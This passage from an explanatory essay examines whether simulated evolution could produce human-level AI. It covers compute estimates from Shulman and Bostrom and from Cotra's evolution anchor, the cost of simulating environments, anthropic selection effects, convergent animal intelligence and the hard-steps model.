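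The encoding can also prevent progress. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work, so Ray designed a small, more tolerant instruction set for Tierra. This made evolution possible, but evolution still stalled. The extra time needed to copy a longer genome can also hold evolution back. Standish, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, found that when nothing offsets this extra time, programs evolve to become extremely simple. But removing the disadvantage is not enough, since it was absent from the run in which programs grew to 526 instructions without becoming more complex.

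Evolving programs are probably limited less by what their encoding can express in principle than by how often a small change produces a working program that does something new. Ray expected Tierra's instructions to be capable of any level of complexity, and the Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which can express any computation. But random changes to Python rarely produce such programs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a language model that has already learned from human code. Its success is therefore weak evidence that evolution could reach the same point from scratch.

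Standish also raises the possibility that life on Earth is a misleading standard. Anyone who studies evolution must live on a planet where it produced complex organisms, however rarely that happens. Evolution could normally end in a permanent standstill, in nature as well as in computers.

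## The cost of repeating the evolution of intelligence on computers

Evolution in artificial worlds has always stalled, but evolution on Earth did produce human intelligence. Several writers have argued that fast enough computers could therefore do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
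2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extraordinarily hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that our ancestors went through.
4. So genetic algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

They call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. In a looser version, engineers can use any method, and the claim is only that a problem solved by blind evolution can't be too hard for people. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution to produce but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. AI developers have mostly relied on gradient training, so their progress is relevant to the looser version but provides little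 evidence about step 3.

Step 3 depends on how much computation it would take to repeat what evolution did. Step 2 depends on how lucky the Earth was.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because a programmer doesn't have to reinvent cells or metabolism. They count neurons rather than animals because scoring a candidate's intelligence probably requires simulating its brain, and scoring usually takes more computation than any other part of evolutionary search.

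About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, a honeybee just under a million, and most smaller insects perhaps a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

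To get through a billion years in one year, a computer has to run every neuron a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOPS to simulate one neuron in real time)

Multiplying this speed by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives the total number of operations. The total doesn't depend on the deadline, because a computer that had ten years could be ten times slower.

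| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons simulated together | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one doesn't and seems to be a thousand times too low. Their least demanding model uses about one operation per second for each neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOPS.

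The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach 10^31 FLOPS after about 100 years, 10^34 after 120 and 10^44 after nearly 190.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on when AI might have as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several biological quantities, or "anchors", as rough guesses at the computation needed to train such an AI. One of them is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation:

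- Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- The typical ancestor had a tiny brain, like that of a nematode worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOPS.
- About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. Today's 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOPS each, perform nearly as much computation per second as all the nematodes. But Cotra left humans out of the estimate because their population was far smaller for most of their history.

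The result is close to the lowest total in the table above, 3 × 10^41, partly because two differences between the estimates happen to cancel out. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply about 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOPS each. Shulman and Bostrom count about 33 times as many neurons, but their least demanding model needs about 1/33 as much computation per neuron.

Estimates for the human brain help narrow the range. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Divided among 10^11 neurons, these figures come to 10^4 and 10^10 FLOPS per neuron. At 10^4, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count would give a total of about 3 × 10^45 FLOP. That is probably too high, because a human neuron has many more connections than the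 average neuron. A total between 10^41 and 10^45 therefore seems more reasonable than the top of their range.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor little weight. The research institute Epoch AI summarises the anchors as follows:

| Anchor | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A neural network as powerful as the brain, in three versions | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
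| A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, on the assumption that human-designed methods are at least as efficient as natural selection.

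### The distance from current training runs

PaLM, a large language model that Google trained in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the computation available for training the leading models has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If so, extrapolating from PaLM suggests that the largest runs in 2026 would take roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is more than 10^14 times as much, so an error of a factor of ten in the extrapolation would hardly matter.

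Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 26 years. But much of this growth comes from spending more money on chips, and spending can't keep rising that fast for 26 years. At the slower pace that Shulman and Bostrom assumed for hardware alone, closing the gap would take almost a century.

Better algorithms could also reduce the computation needed. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they have recently contributed about a threefold gain each year, compared with about 1.3-fold in Cotra's forecast, and attributes most of the forecast's error to this difference. (It also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.) However, these gains apply to the methods developers now use to train neural networks, and a simulation of evolution wouldn't automatically benefit from them.

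### Savings from selecting for intelligence

A programmer would have no reason to copy natural evolution exactly. Natural selection was not aiming at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which this made it an inefficient way of producing intelligence:

- Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them.
- In a deadly environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning.
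- Much selection acts on unrelated traits, such as immune systems that compete with parasites.
- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and each one wastes an organism.
- Natural mutation makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- Populations get stuck on local optima that a programmer might notice and avoid.

A programmer could also use shorter tests. If a one-minute test were as informative as a month of life, it would cut the computation by a factor of about 43,000. A smaller population might cut it by much more. In MacKay's model of a sexual species, a population well above the square root of the genome's length gains information about as fast as a far larger one. By that standard, most of the 10^21 worms were unnecessary. But MacKay's populations start with plenty of variation, while a species that has to wait for rare mutations benefits from every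 extra birth.

Shulman and Bostrom can't say how large the total saving would be, and write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten. This range is so wide that it decides the whole question:

| Cost before savings (FLOP) | After 5 orders | After 10 orders | After 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
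| 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |

Only a reduction in computation of 25 orders of magnitude would bring any of these within reach of current computers. In the top row, it would let a single graphics card running at 10^14 FLOPS evolve human-level intelligence in five minutes. Researchers have already run much larger evolutionary searches than that without coming close to human-level intelligence, so if reductions that large are possible, nobody knows how to achieve them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubt that reducing the computation could rescue step 3.

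Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. But selecting directly for a goal can fail, as it did in the harder maze, and some of the apparent waste in natural evolution may have preserved intermediate steps toward intelligence.

### An environment that nature had for free

Both estimates cover only the simulation of brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so simulating their behavior also requires simulating the animal's surroundings. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a simulated board as well as a neural network.

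Simulating the environment could add a negligible or overwhelming amount of computation. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS. Running one copy for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP needed for the brains. But one copy couldn't hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the computation for the brains. If only 10 billion larger animals needed one each, the total would be 5 × 10^37 FLOP, which is also negligible.

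Estimates for the whole planet are even less certain. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several, including one of 10^60 FLOP for simulating every molecule. Another, by Ege Erdil, is 10^45 FLOP, the most computation that any computer could theoretically perform with the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit on efficiency with the efficiency of the human brain and got 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly less than Cotra's figure. They treat this as an upper bound. However, the Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOPS on 20 watts could turn this much energy into nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP. Their figure is therefore an upper bound only if less than a millionth of the sunlight ended up powering computation in animals. That may well be true, since most sunlight never reaches a living thing.

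Shulman and Bostrom expect a much simpler environment to be enough. They think it unlikely that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature, and suggest an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They reject giving simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, because the robots would be limited to real time and important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

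Nobody knows how much computation it would take to simulate the least detailed world that could produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out what that world would be like, and made little progress. They also point out that guessing at a smaller world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was to rely on what evolution needed instead of speculating about what might be enough.

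### What our own existence can tell us

The estimates so far assume that simulating one Earth's worth of evolution is enough. If only one planet in a million with animals ever produces human-level intelligence, a programmer would have to repeat the simulation about a million times, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report a correction of up to a factor of a million.

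Our existence doesn't rule out the possibility that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to evolve. If it evolves on only one planet in 10^1,000, the inhabitants of that planet will still find that it evolved there. This is an observation selection effect, because intelligence had to evolve for anyone to ask how hard it was. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. We would still be here if sonar had never evolved, so its evolution is evidence that sonar isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

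Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

- According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for theories on which many observers exist.

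They illustrate the difference with a god who tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is 10 or lower.

| | Odds on waking | Odds after learning the number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

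With SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, because everyone wakes up either way. A low number is evidence for heads, because everyone would have one after heads but only 1% would after tails. With SIA, you start out strongly favouring tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people, and the low number cancels this out.

If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, SSA implies that our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all such beings come from planets where it did. But SIA implies that our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it evolves on most planets with life, there should be 10^1,000 times as many observers like us as there would be if it evolved on one planet in 10^1,000. Even if all the other evidence favoured the rare case by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still lead us to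 overwhelmingly favour the common case.

SIA does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as the Earth. If it were very common, aliens might have settled here before us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the universe's resources go unused.

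This would support step 2 of the argument almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. SIA also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one. Readers who find that unacceptable have to look at the biological evidence, as SSA requires.

### Octopuses and crows

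The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our line of descent. Any trait that also evolved in other lines was probably not extremely hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The lines leading to humans and crows split about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are comparable to great apes in some respects.

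In *A Multi-Trait Embodied Framework for the Evolution of Brains and Cognition*, Coombs and Trestman compared 35 traits in 17 groups of animals and identified only three groups with complex brains and cognition. Complex brains are therefore uncommon, but since they arose three separate times, evolving them probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

The evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems arose only once. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them depend on light-sensitive proteins that a shared ancestor already had.

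No evolutionary line except ours has reached human-level intelligence. This may be partly because the first species to reach it takes over the niche. Humans have caused many extinctions, and all the other hominids are gone. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in ways that don't extend to human abilities, just as a program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.

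### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared after a period similar in length to the Sun's lifetime, although biology and the burning of a star have no obvious connection. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence. So Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that it evolves only on the few planets where, by chance, it appears before the star burns out.

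The model assumes that evolution had to pass through n "hard" steps in a fixed order, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. Everything else happens comparatively quickly. Let t_h be the habitable period. Among the rare planets that complete all n steps in time, the share that has finished by time t is

(t/t_h)^n

and the average time of step m, as Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives it, is

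m × t_h/(n + 1)

The lucky planets therefore complete their hard steps at roughly even intervals, however hard each one is. If a step occurs within the habitable period, it is about equally likely to occur at any moment in it, whether its average wait is 100 billion years or 10^1,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will seem to take about as long as one that normally takes ten.

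The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t_h is about 5.6 billion years:

| Number of hard steps | Average time of the last step (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as humans did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 42% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 1 in 3 billion |

The timing is good evidence against a long series of lucky accidents, but it doesn't limit how unlikely any one step was. Carter assumed a habitable period of 10 billion years, which is consistent with only one or two unlikely steps.

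The computation a simulation needs depends heavily on when the hard steps occurred. A programmer who starts with artificial neurons doesn't have to repeat the origin of life, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the human line split from that of chimpanzees 6 million years ago. If there were four hard steps and the appearance of humans was the last, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is about 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4%. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight published lists of candidate hard steps. Only the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens* are on all eight. If the origin of *Homo sapiens* was a hard step, a simulation that began with the first neurons would usually fail, even with all the computation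 in Cotra's estimate.

### Slow chemistry instead of luck

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter assumed that only the difficulty of the steps had delayed evolution, but the early Earth may have been unable to support complex cells, animals or humans. Each would then have had to wait for the planet to change, so humans would appear late even if every step was likely once conditions allowed it. The fact that a step appears to have happened only once is also weak evidence that it was improbable, since other lineages may have taken it and died out. They claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

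Watson accepts that the planet caused long delays but still argues that evolution included hard steps. Bacteria that release oxygen evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the spread of large animals. Without delays, the formula for the last step gives n = 4.5/1.1, or about four. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of delay gives n = 3.0/1.1, which agrees with Watson's result of two or three steps. Watson's favoured candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. Both came long before the first neurons, so neither would add to the computation needed to evolve intelligence in a simulation. Watson also argues that hard steps explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, which Mills and colleagues' alternative doesn't explain by itself.

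On either account, much of the time that evolution took may have little to do with how hard intelligence is to find. A computer doesn't have to wait for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen. This somewhat supports step 2 of the argument, at least for the period since nervous systems appeared, but it doesn't lower the estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which already leaves out everything before that period.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of luck that neither the timing nor the octopuses would reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but only one design in a million can ever be extended to human-level intelligence. Suppose also that the first design to appear spreads everywhere and keeps others from becoming established. Planets where human-level intelligence evolved would have a history much like the Earth's, with several kinds of clever animal, because all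 those animals would have inherited the lucky design. A simulation that started with a random design would fail 999,999 times in a million, unless the programmer could recognise a dead end early and try another.
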